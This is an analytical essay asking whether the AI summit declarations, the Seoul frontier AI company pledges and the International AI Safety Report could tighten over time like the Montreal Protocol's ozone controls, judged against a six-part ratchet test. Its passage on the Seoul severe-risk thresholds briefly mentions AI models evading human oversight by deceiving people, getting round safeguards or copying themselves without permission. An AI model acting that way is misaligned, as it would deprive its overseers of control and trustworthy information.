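# Whether the AI summits and voluntary frontier AI commitments can become a ratchet

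## The summits, the company pledges and the scientific report in outline

The AI summits are a series of international meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no underlying treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host government chooses the theme and organises the meeting.

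The summits have produced government declarations, safety pledges by AI companies and the International AI Safety Report. The most detailed pledges date from Seoul. The report, written by a group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, assesses what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. None of the three creates a legal duty by itself. Some people nevertheless hope that they will grow stricter with time, because governments repeatedly tightened the international controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, which also began weak.

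### Frontier AI

Much of what governments and companies have agreed at the summits concerns "frontier AI". The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating and answering questions about chemistry. The declaration also includes some single-purpose systems that could cause comparable harm. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies that made pledges at Seoul adopted almost the same definition but left out single-purpose systems. Their text is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies.

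This definition is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it in December 2026 because developers have since released better ones. Some researchers define the term by danger instead. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. An old model with such capabilities would still count under the Oxford definition, even after better models overtake it. Summit documents mostly use the relative sense.

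### The summits in order of date

The UK brought together about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second day, some countries and companies agreed a plan for governments to test new models before release. The UK also presented its new AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models and researching their risks.

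*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of such a meeting to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. At the first meeting, South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit (UK government, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023).

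South Korea and the UK co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met by video on the first day, and ministers met on the second. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains a declaration by ten countries and the EU, an annexed statement of intent on cooperation in safety science, and a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU. China took part in person, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024) does not list it as a signatory. Sixteen companies made separate pledges on the first day.

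**Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025.** France hosted the AI Action Summit with India as co-host, and participants came from more than 100 countries. The summit produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, but the United States and the UK declined. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reported their reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry, and a spokesman for the British prime minister said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

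**New Delhi, February 2026.** India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series in the Global South and by far the largest. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) puts attendance at roughly 600,000, with 22 heads of state or government and delegations from more than 100 countries. The main document was the New Delhi Declaration, which the United States, China, Russia and the UK all endorsed. Thirteen companies signed a separate set of pledges.

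Sources differ on how many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, partly because endorsements kept arriving after the summit closed. The Indian news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), counted 88 countries and organisations on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. Singh and colleagues put the number at 92, though their essays are inconsistent about whether it includes international organisations or only countries.

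**Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027.** The Swiss government plans to invite governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society to a meeting on "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme. There is no draft outcome document yet. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that the aim is to develop partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches with an effect beyond the event. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit, in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

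### Declarations by governments

All the declarations that governments have signed at the summits are non-binding, which means that the signatories did not intend to create legal obligations. States that conclude a treaty, by contrast, intend international law to govern it. Many need their parliament's consent first, and a state that breaks the treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties. A government that departs from a non-binding declaration commits no such wrong, but it may still suffer politically, because other governments, journalists and its own voters can compare its conduct with the text.

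*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, repeatedly calls the charters and guidelines it mentions "voluntary and non-binding". The earlier declarations do not use the phrase, but they have the same legal status.

A non-binding text can still have practical effects. Singh and colleagues credit the Bletchley summit with prompting several governments to set up their own AI safety institutes. Governments can also agree on a non-binding text quickly and join it easily. New Zealand was not on the original Bletchley list but added its name almost a year later, in October 2024, and the other signatories did not need to reopen the document.

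### Pledges by companies

Companies took part from the beginning. Days before the Bletchley summit, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published descriptions of their safety policies. At the summit, the participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Two sets of promises already existed: one that companies had made to the US government, and a code of conduct that the G7 had drawn up under Japan's presidency.

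The Seoul company commitments, officially the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, were more detailed and consist of eight numbered undertakings. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories, which include the main American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes later additions up to 7 February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20, including the chipmaker NVIDIA.

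Each signatory pledged to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers the frameworks of twelve developers.

Most safety frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that are supposed to trigger safeguards or a halt. For example, a company might set a threshold at the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It tests each new model for that ability, during training or before release. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company goes ahead under its ordinary precautions. If the model reaches it, the company has to add protections, such as filters against dangerous requests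 and tighter security around the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy. If those protections prove inadequate, the company is supposed to hold the model back. The company itself normally chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests and judges the result.

According to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), the 13 companies that signed in New Delhi promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, and to test models better in languages and cultures that developers have tended to neglect. Neither promise concerns thresholds for severe risk.

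A company's pledge also differs in law from a state's promise, even when the wording is similar. States can bind themselves to one another under international law, usually by treaty, but a public statement can be enough if the state intends to be bound by it. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its leaders' announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The governments at the AI summits could therefore have taken on legal obligations, but they chose not to.

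Companies cannot bind themselves in that way. They are not parties to treaties of this kind, and a government has no claim under international law against a foreign company that drops a safety pledge. Any legal force has to come from the domestic law of the countries where the company does business. A general announcement of good intentions is not ordinarily a contract. Consumer protection and securities laws may penalise a company that misleads its customers or investors about its safety practices, but a company that openly weakens its policy often misleads no one.

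A state has to legislate for a pledge to become a general legal duty. Treaties also reach companies through states. The ozone agreements, for example, place obligations on states, and each state must control the firms that make and trade ozone-depleting chemicals on its territory.

### The International AI Safety Report

The third strand began at Bletchley as a "State of the Science" report. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned Bengio to chair the writing group. Academics were to write the report, advised by an international panel that included representatives of the participating countries. All the countries present welcomed the plan.

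An interim version, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, appeared shortly before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final version. The first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. The report is meant to give governments a common account of the evidence, and Bengio's group has no power to set rules. The United Nations has a separate scientific panel on AI, for which participants in the Paris summit also declared their support.

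### The question

Several people close to the summits expected from the outset that voluntary measures would lead to firmer ones. The UK government recorded that multiple participants at Bletchley suggested existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. Some raised the idea that developers might in certain circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it. Participants put both suggestions on a list of more ambitious policies for later summits. Bengio welcomed the pledges that companies announced at Seoul and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said the pledges helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. After New Delhi, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan that he hoped for a process leading to binding international agreements.

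The US government does not share that last hope. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised international oversight of AI in his speech in New Delhi.

The ozone controls are the main precedent for the hopeful view. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limited cuts in a small number of chemicals, and they later tightened those limits many times. An arrangement that does this reliably can be called a ratchet. Its obligations are reviewed on a schedule, the parties have an agreed procedure for tightening them, and loosening them is hard. The question is whether the declarations, the company pledges, the scientific report or the laws that followed them contain anything that could work the same way.

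## How the ozone controls were tightened, and what makes an agreement a ratchet

The ozone regime began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which limited no chemicals. Governments concluded it in response to a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that shields the earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Chemists had shown the reaction in the laboratory, but there was no clear evidence yet that CFCs were destroying ozone in the atmosphere (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

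*Article 2* of the convention, published online by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the parties' general obligations to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, share research, and cooperate on future protocols. It contains no figures or dates. But the convention also created a standing conference of its parties and rules for adopting protocols, so governments already had somewhere to negotiate when they became willing to accept limits.

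### The limits of 1987

They accepted limits two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), covered eight chemicals: five CFCs and three halons, which are used mainly to fight fires. An American negotiator recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that governments had picked these eight for the initial negotiations.

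Each party had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Halons were subject only to a freeze, starting in 1992. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay these controls by ten years.

The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments do not simply add up tonnes, because some chemicals destroy more ozone than others. They multiply the amount of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, a number that compares its effect with that of CFC-11. For a group of chemicals the calculation is:

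consumption = sum over all chemicals of (potential × (production + imports − exports))

In 1986, a hypothetical country made 60,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which has an ozone-depletion potential of 1.0, and 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a potential of 0.8. It exported 8,000 tonnes of the CFC-12 and imported nothing, so its consumption was 1.0 × 52,000 plus 0.8 × 10,000, or 60,000 weighted tonnes. Every later limit on its CFC consumption is a percentage of that weighted total.

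### Review and adjustment

Two articles of the protocol made repeated tightening possible. UNEP's *Article 6* requires the parties to assess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years thereafter. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Panel members included people from the industries that used the chemicals. The parties first set up four panels and later merged two, leaving three that cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The parties therefore learn both how bad the damage is and how quickly industry could stop using a chemical.

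The current wording of Article 2(9), given in UNEP's *Article 2*, lets the parties use the results to decide on further reductions of any chemical already listed. These decisions are called adjustments. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must then try to reach consensus, and may vote only if they fail. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notifies all the parties of the decision. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after that notice unless it sets another date.

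A country's parliament therefore does not have to approve an adjustment before it becomes binding in international law, because the country consented in advance when it ratified the protocol. In most other treaty systems, a state can refuse to ratify a new obligation or opt out of it. DeSombre was astonished that scholars had written so little about the procedure.

In practice, adjustments took less than a year to come into force after they were adopted. The parties adopted their first adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these came into force on 7 March 1991. They adopted another set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), these took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996.

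### The voting rule before and after 1990

Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The largest consumers, mainly industrialised countries, could therefore together block a proposal, however many other states supported it.

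The London Amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), kept the two-thirds requirement but replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of the developing and the developed countries voting.

Suppose 90 parties vote on a faster phase-out, 60 of them developing countries and 30 developed. All 30 developed countries and 30 of the developing ones vote in favour, giving 60 votes out of 90, exactly two-thirds. Under the 1987 rule the proposal would pass if those 60 countries accounted for at least half of consumption. Under the London rule it would fail, because 30 out of 60 developing countries is not a majority.

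The change gave developing countries a collective veto shortly before many of them took on obligations. It also meant that large consumers could no longer block a proposal through their share of consumption. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, but the rule still matters because a government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it.

### One year's limit, revised twice

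The table shows the effect on the limit for a single year, giving what a developed country could consume in 1996 under three successive texts. The figures in tonnes are for the invented country above. The last column gives the most it could produce, which is higher because each text allowed some extra production to supply developing countries.

| Text | Consumption allowed in 1996, as a share of 1986 | Consumption in weighted tonnes | Maximum production in weighted tonnes |
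|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 80% | 48,000 | 61,200 |
| London adjustments, 1990 | 50% | 30,000 | 40,800 |
| Copenhagen adjustments, 1992 | 0%, except for agreed essential uses | 0 | 10,200 |

The 1987 figure is 80 per cent because the cut to 50 per cent would not have started until mid-1998. In London the parties brought that cut forward to 1995, and added a cut to 15 per cent in 1997 and a complete phase-out in 2000. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) contains the text. It keeps the earlier annual freeze, even though it allows 150 per cent of the 1986 level between July 1991 and December 1992, because that period lasts 18 months. The parties used the longer period to move their accounts from a July start to the calendar year.

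The London text also committed the parties to another review in 1992, "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". They met in Copenhagen that November and brought the phase-out forward by four years. UNEP's *Annex I* (1992) sets the new limits at 25 per cent from 1994 and zero from 1 January 1996. The two revisions also lowered the halon limit for 1996, first from 100 per cent to 50 per cent and then to zero.

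New evidence drove both decisions. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, traces two claims that scientists made in 1985: that ozone over Antarctica was falling drastically every spring, and that the ozone layer was thinning worldwide. Researchers largely settled both claims in the year after the protocol, and calls to eliminate CFCs then spread. The expert panels reported in 1989 that the 1987 cuts were inadequate, and in 1991 that industry could manage a faster phase-out.

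The procedure allowed the parties to turn this evidence into binding limits within months, without drafting a new treaty each time, though it did not produce the evidence itself. DeSombre argues that governments could not have negotiated the later controls in 1985 or 1987, and that the earlier, weaker agreements made those controls possible.

### Amendments, and the meetings of 1997 and 1999

Adjustments can change controls only on chemicals the protocol already covers. To add a chemical or create a new duty, the parties need an amendment, which follows the slower procedure in *Article 9* of the Vienna Convention. Two-thirds of the protocol's parties present and voting can adopt the text, but it binds only the states that ratify it. Unless the parties set a different number, two-thirds of them must ratify it before it comes into force. For the London Amendment, they required only 20 ratifications.

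The London Amendment extended the controls to carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as a less harmful substitute for CFCs, and methyl bromide, a pesticide. By September 1999, according to DeSombre, 170 states had joined the protocol, but only 136 had ratified the London Amendment, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment and 24 the 1997 amendment. In UNEP's *Decision II/16* (1990), the parties had already recommended a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments, and in UNEP's *Decision IX/10* (1997) they were still urging states to ratify.

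At their Montreal meeting in September 1997, the parties used both procedures, adjustment and amendment. The adjustments would take effect six months after the United Nations gave notice of them, but the amendment had to wait for ratification. The adjustments brought forward the phase-out of methyl bromide in developed countries from 2010 to 2005. The amendment required states to license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals, because smuggling had become a serious problem. In Beijing in 1999, the parties reduced the amount of CFCs that developed countries could still produce for export to developing ones. They also adopted an amendment that limited the production of HCFCs and added bromochloromethane to the controlled chemicals.

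UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some were large, such as the CFC phase-out, and others were small. In Vienna in 1995, for example, the parties lowered one number in the formula for the HCFC limit from 3.1 to 2.8 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

### Reasons to join, comply and stay

The power to tighten limits is little use if states leave when the limits become expensive. The protocol's drafters gave states several reasons to stay.

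The strongest pressure to join came from trade restrictions. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original eight chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 the London Amendment banned exports of them to non-parties. A country outside the protocol would gradually lose its suppliers and customers, unless the parties found that it was complying with the controls anyway and had submitted data to prove it. The London Amendment also applied these bans chemical by chemical. A state that had joined the protocol but had not accepted the controls on carbon tetrachloride, for example, counted as a non-party for trade in that chemical. This put pressure on states to ratify amendments too.

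Developing countries also received money. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London, pays developing countries' agreed extra costs of meeting the controls. Developed countries finance it according to the scale the UN uses for its own budget. A 14-member committee, balanced between the two groups, decides what to fund. At its third meeting, it rejected all the work programmes the international agencies had submitted because they were confusing and overlapped.

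This support was also a condition, because under the London text the ability of developing countries to comply "will depend upon" the funding and technology they receive. A country that cannot comply because the money has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not bring non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider its case.

Each party must report its production, imports and exports for the baseline year within three months of joining. It must then report annually, within nine months of the end of each year. Other governments can use these figures to calculate whether a party has kept within its limit.

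In 1987 the parties left the decision on how to handle violations to their first meeting. Victor (1996) studied the resulting non-compliance procedure after its first six years. The procedure's main body, an Implementation Committee of ten parties, examines cases and makes recommendations. A party can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can raise a case. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the party's rights under the protocol.

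The parties have generally preferred help to punishment. When Russia could not meet the deadline for CFCs after the collapse of the Soviet economy, they gave it more time. Some of its production probably supplied the black market. In the mid-1990s, industry estimated that smugglers might have supplied up to 20 per cent of the CFCs then in use. DeSombre nevertheless judged that smuggling would not threaten the regime in the long run, because most of the demand came from older car air conditioners that owners would soon replace.

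### What made the controls hard to loosen

The adjustment procedure can loosen controls as well as tighten them. Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions", and nothing in it expressly prevents the parties from raising a limit. In 2018 the parties used the procedure to relax the controls slightly, letting developed countries use a small remaining allowance of HCFCs for a few extra purposes, such as servicing old fire-protection equipment. The size of the allowance stayed the same.

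Several features still make loosening much harder than tightening. A party can adopt stricter rules at home, as Article 2(11) confirms, but it can relax a limit only by persuading most of the other parties. The protocol does not allow reservations, so a state cannot join and exclude the articles it dislikes. A party may withdraw only after it has been bound by the CFC controls for four years, and it must give a year's notice and face the trade bans once it leaves.

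The schedules matter at least as much. Each adjustment sets dates for a series of cuts, which take effect unless the parties agree to stop them, so the next cut happens even if a meeting ends in deadlock. The negotiators of 1987 let the parties cancel the planned cut to 50 per cent, but only by a two-thirds vote representing at least two-thirds of total consumption. A vote to tighten the controls had to represent only half of total consumption.

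Industry's investment in substitutes was a practical barrier to relaxing the controls. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980 and started again in 1986, once international controls looked likely. DeSombre takes this history from *Ozone Diplomacy*, by Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator. By 1988 DuPont and AT&T were announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses. Other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced, so they would sell only if customers could no longer buy CFCs cheaply. A company that had invested in such a substitute would lose money if governments relaxed the controls. The United States also taxed CFCs from 1990, at $1.37 per pound at first and $5.35 by 1995, which made the substitutes more attractive.

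The ozone regime also benefited from circumstances that DeSombre considers fortunate rather than achievements of the treaty. There were few producers, the science became clear quickly, and the same companies could sell both the old chemicals and the new ones. Whether similar circumstances exist for AI is a separate question from whether an AI agreement has comparable mechanisms.

### A six-part test

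The machinery can be reduced to six features. An arrangement that has all of them works in the way the ozone controls did.

1. There is a measurable obligation with a baseline. An outsider must be able to tell whether a party has met it, and whether a new version is stricter than the old one. In the ozone regime, the obligation is a percentage of consumption in a fixed year. A promise to act "appropriately" fails.

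2. A review takes place on a schedule. The date must come from the agreement, so that a government or company cannot avoid the review by failing to call a meeting. The ozone parties must assess their controls at least every four years.

3. Experts assess the evidence, and their assessment feeds the review. A good scientific report is not enough by itself. The people who can change the obligation must be required to consider it, as Article 6 requires of the ozone parties.

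4. Those in charge can tighten the obligation without every party's fresh consent. The ozone parties can do this by adjustment. If each party has to agree again each time, the most reluctant one can keep its own obligation where it is.

5. A legal or practical barrier makes loosening harder than tightening. A voting rule can do this, and so can automatic deadlines or investments that would lose value.

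6. Parties report on what they have done, failure to comply has consequences, and there are reasons to stay in. Otherwise a party can ignore a stricter obligation or leave. The ozone regime has annual data, the Implementation Committee, the trade bans and the fund.

An arrangement is a ratchet only if it has scheduled review, the power to tighten and the barrier to loosening. The other three features determine whether the ratchet works. Nobody can tell which way the rules have moved without a baseline, and the parties have little basis for a tighter limit without expert assessment. Without reporting and consequences, the limits may get stricter on paper while conduct stays the same.

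An arrangement can partly meet a condition. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, for example, need each state's consent, but the trade bans make refusal expensive. Obligations can also get stricter several times without a ratchet, simply because the parties want them to, so a record of tightening is evidence only that the parties were willing. Showing a ratchet also requires a reason why the next review will happen and why the earlier gains would survive if the parties became less willing.

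### Revision and rigidity

Many arrangements are revised regularly without being ratchets. A central bank reviews its interest rate on fixed dates, using expert forecasts, without binding anyone to keep the rate where it is. It can lower the rate as easily as it raised it, and people want it to have that flexibility.

Parson (1998), in *The Montreal Protocol*, describes the protocol as the first "adaptive" global environmental regime, meaning that it pursues a fixed goal but revises its controls and institutions in response to new knowledge. An adaptive regime need not be a ratchet. If scientists found that a chemical was harmless, the parties to an adaptive regime should relax the controls on it, and the ozone parties do have the power to remove a chemical from the protocol's lists. A ratchet makes such a correction harder. This is a drawback when the first version of a rule may be mistaken,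 because the parties may be stuck with a strict rule that does little good.

The other extreme is a rule that is merely hard to change, such as the Vienna Convention. Amending it takes consensus or a three-quarters vote, followed by ratification, so it is as hard to strengthen as to weaken. Its general obligations are as weak as they were in 1985, and all the tightening has taken place under the protocol. A law that bans companies from dropping a safety promise would have the same limitation if it had no way to make the promise stricter.

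### Methyl bromide and the use of exemptions

Exemptions test whether the controls are really hard to loosen. The CFC and halon phase-outs allow uses the parties agree are essential. The parties set up a process in 1992 to judge applications for these exemptions, and have refused a number of them. Methyl bromide was a harder case. Farmers used it to kill pests in soil before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and many, especially in the United States, argued that the alternatives did not work well enough.

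Developed countries had to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide in 2005. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* makes an exception for what the parties agree are "critical uses". A country nominates a use, experts check whether a technically and economically feasible alternative exists, and the parties decide how much to allow, usually for one year.

In March 2004 the parties approved American critical uses of methyl bromide for 2005, the phase-out year, that came to about 35 per cent of the country's 1991 consumption. This was more than the 30 per cent allowed in 2004, although the parties held new production to 30 per cent and expected stocks to cover the rest. A commentary on the international relations website E-IR calls the dispute over methyl bromide the protocol's "moment of uncertainty".

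The critical-use exemption weakened the ratchet but did not remove it, because the limit stayed at zero and each exemption expired. A country that wanted another had to nominate the use again, defend it before experts and win the other parties' agreement. American critical uses shrank almost every year and ended after 2016. If each country had been able to declare its own uses critical, the exemption could have become permanent, and the phase-out would have failed the fifth part of the test.

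Methyl bromide used to fumigate goods for quarantine or before shipment does not count towards a country's limits, so a government can comply fully with the zero limit and still fumigate cargo with it every year. Governments do not have to apply for this exemption or renew it. A ratchet tightens only what its obligations cover, and those who draft the first version may leave out the activity that later proves hardest to control.

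### The Paris climate agreement

People often describe the 2015 Paris Agreement as having a "ratchet mechanism", so it is the closest rival to the ozone regime as a model. Each country sets its own pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions and must submit a new one every five years. Under Article 4(3), each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one. The parties also hold a global stocktake every five years, which draws on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

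The agreement clearly passes the tests of scheduled review and of expert assessment that feeds into it. It only partly passes the test of measurable obligations, because countries choose their own baselines and forms of target. Brazil, for example, had promised to cut its emissions in 2030 to 43 per cent below the 2005 level, and it repeated that percentage in 2020. But it had since raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 billion tonnes to 2.8 billion, so its permitted emissions in 2030 rose from about 1.2 billion tonnes to 1.6 billion. Brazil returned to the lower level in 2023.

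The agreement lacks the power to tighten. The stocktake can show that the pledges taken together are too weak, but the parties cannot vote to strengthen any country's pledge. Each country decides how to respond.

The Paris Agreement's barrier to loosening is more debatable. The treaty says a country may change its current pledge "with a view to enhancing" it, but doesn't say it may weaken one. Supporters add that a government that submits a weaker pledge will face criticism from other governments and its own voters. Most second-round pledges were stronger than the first. But lawyers generally read the word "will" in Article 4(3) as a strong expectation rather than a duty, because the drafters used "shall" where they meant to impose one. The committee that oversees compliance cannot punish anyone, the treaty does not ban trade with outsiders, and a country can leave with a year's notice after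 its first three years. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again in January 2026.

Under Paris, governments therefore revise their national targets on a schedule and are expected to make them more ambitious. That expectation has some force while governments care about meeting it, but the agreement can do little to constrain a government that stops caring. It would come close to the ozone model if the parties could raise national targets by a qualified majority after each stocktake. Governments deliberately withheld that power in 2015 so that all of them would join.

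## Whether the summits can review and tighten what governments agreed

Governments have promised less at the AI summits than they did in the Paris climate agreement. Two parts of the six-part test, scheduled review and the power to tighten, apply directly to the summit texts they signed.

### Dates, follow-up tasks and procedures

The only future date in the Bletchley Declaration is 2024, when the signatories "look forward to meeting again". Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to build "respective risk-based policies" in their own countries. They added that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They gave nobody the job of checking whether each government had written its policy.

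The three Seoul texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published together, go somewhat further. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders looked forward to a third gathering in France. In the annexed Statement of Intent, they said they intended to coordinate their work on safety science and "report progress", but not when or to whom. In the Ministerial Statement, governments planned to identify thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, which was the only task with a deadline that they took on in any of the declarations.

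In Paris, the signatories listed four coming events at which they would "follow up on our commitments", according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada. These were a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the 2025 World AI Conference and the AI for Good Global Summit. Other organisers ran all four, and the signatories did not ask any of them to check what governments had done since Seoul. They did not mention the next summit in their own series, even though its host, India, was co-hosting the Paris summit.

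The Paris signatories repeated one promise that governments later kept, which was to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance. The UN General Assembly had already agreed to this in its Global Digital Compact of 2024. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). It ended without new promises, and the United Nations (2026) published the co-chairs' observations, noting that they were "not a negotiated outcome document". Because the General Assembly mandated the Dialogue, it is better evidence that the UN can keep to a plan than that the summits can.

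The New Delhi Declaration sets no date for future work. In the version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsers "look forward to continued cooperation" that will turn their aspirations into concrete actions.

The summits fail the test of scheduled review because they have no fixed agenda item for reviewing earlier promises. A host can hold a full summit without anyone mentioning the promises made at the last one. Governments do meet often enough, and the AI summits have been much more frequent than the ozone regime's four-yearly assessments. Seoul followed Bletchley after less than seven months, Paris followed Seoul after less than nine, and New Delhi came a year later. Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi, the longest gap so far.

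The summits more clearly fail the test of whether they can tighten what governments agreed. None of the declarations contains a voting rule or a procedure for changing an earlier text. Each summit produces a new document, and a government that dislikes it can decline to sign. Suppose 60 of 90 countries in Geneva want developers to submit their most capable models for independent testing before release. They can put this in a declaration and sign it, but the other 30 countries' obligations will not change. Under the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, the same 60 votes could bind the other 30.

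The older declarations also stay in place when governments sign a new one, and nobody has withdrawn from them or repealed them. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration after its minister had signed the more specific Seoul statement. A government that wants to appear consistent can cite whichever text suits it.

### The plan for severe-risk thresholds

The ministers at Seoul came closest to giving the summits something measurable. They acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model would pose severe risks if nobody took precautions. They also described two capabilities that could produce such risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards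 or copying itself without permission.

An agreed threshold would have worked rather like the 1986 baseline in the ozone regime. If 27 governments had settled how much help with a biological weapon counts as "meaningful", and how to test for it, each could have asked its own developers to run the same test. Outsiders could have seen which models crossed the threshold. A later summit could have lowered it, and everyone could have seen that the new version was stricter.

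The ministers wrote cautiously that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. A government could meet that by sending a paper to a meeting. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described the same passage more boldly, as 27 nations committing to work together on severe risks. MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, wrote in its summary that ministers agreed to collaborate on establishing the thresholds. Readers of the headlines could reasonably have expected a set of thresholds by February 2025.

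Some relevant work took place in those nine months. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI in the summer of 2024. France and India also convened a working group on AI governance for the Paris summit. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by co-chairs Singh and Verdier, says the group brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, and met for seven months. Governments could have used the group to work on thresholds, but it had the much broader job of finding points of consensus and mapping the whole field of AI governance, from technical standards to ethics guidelines.

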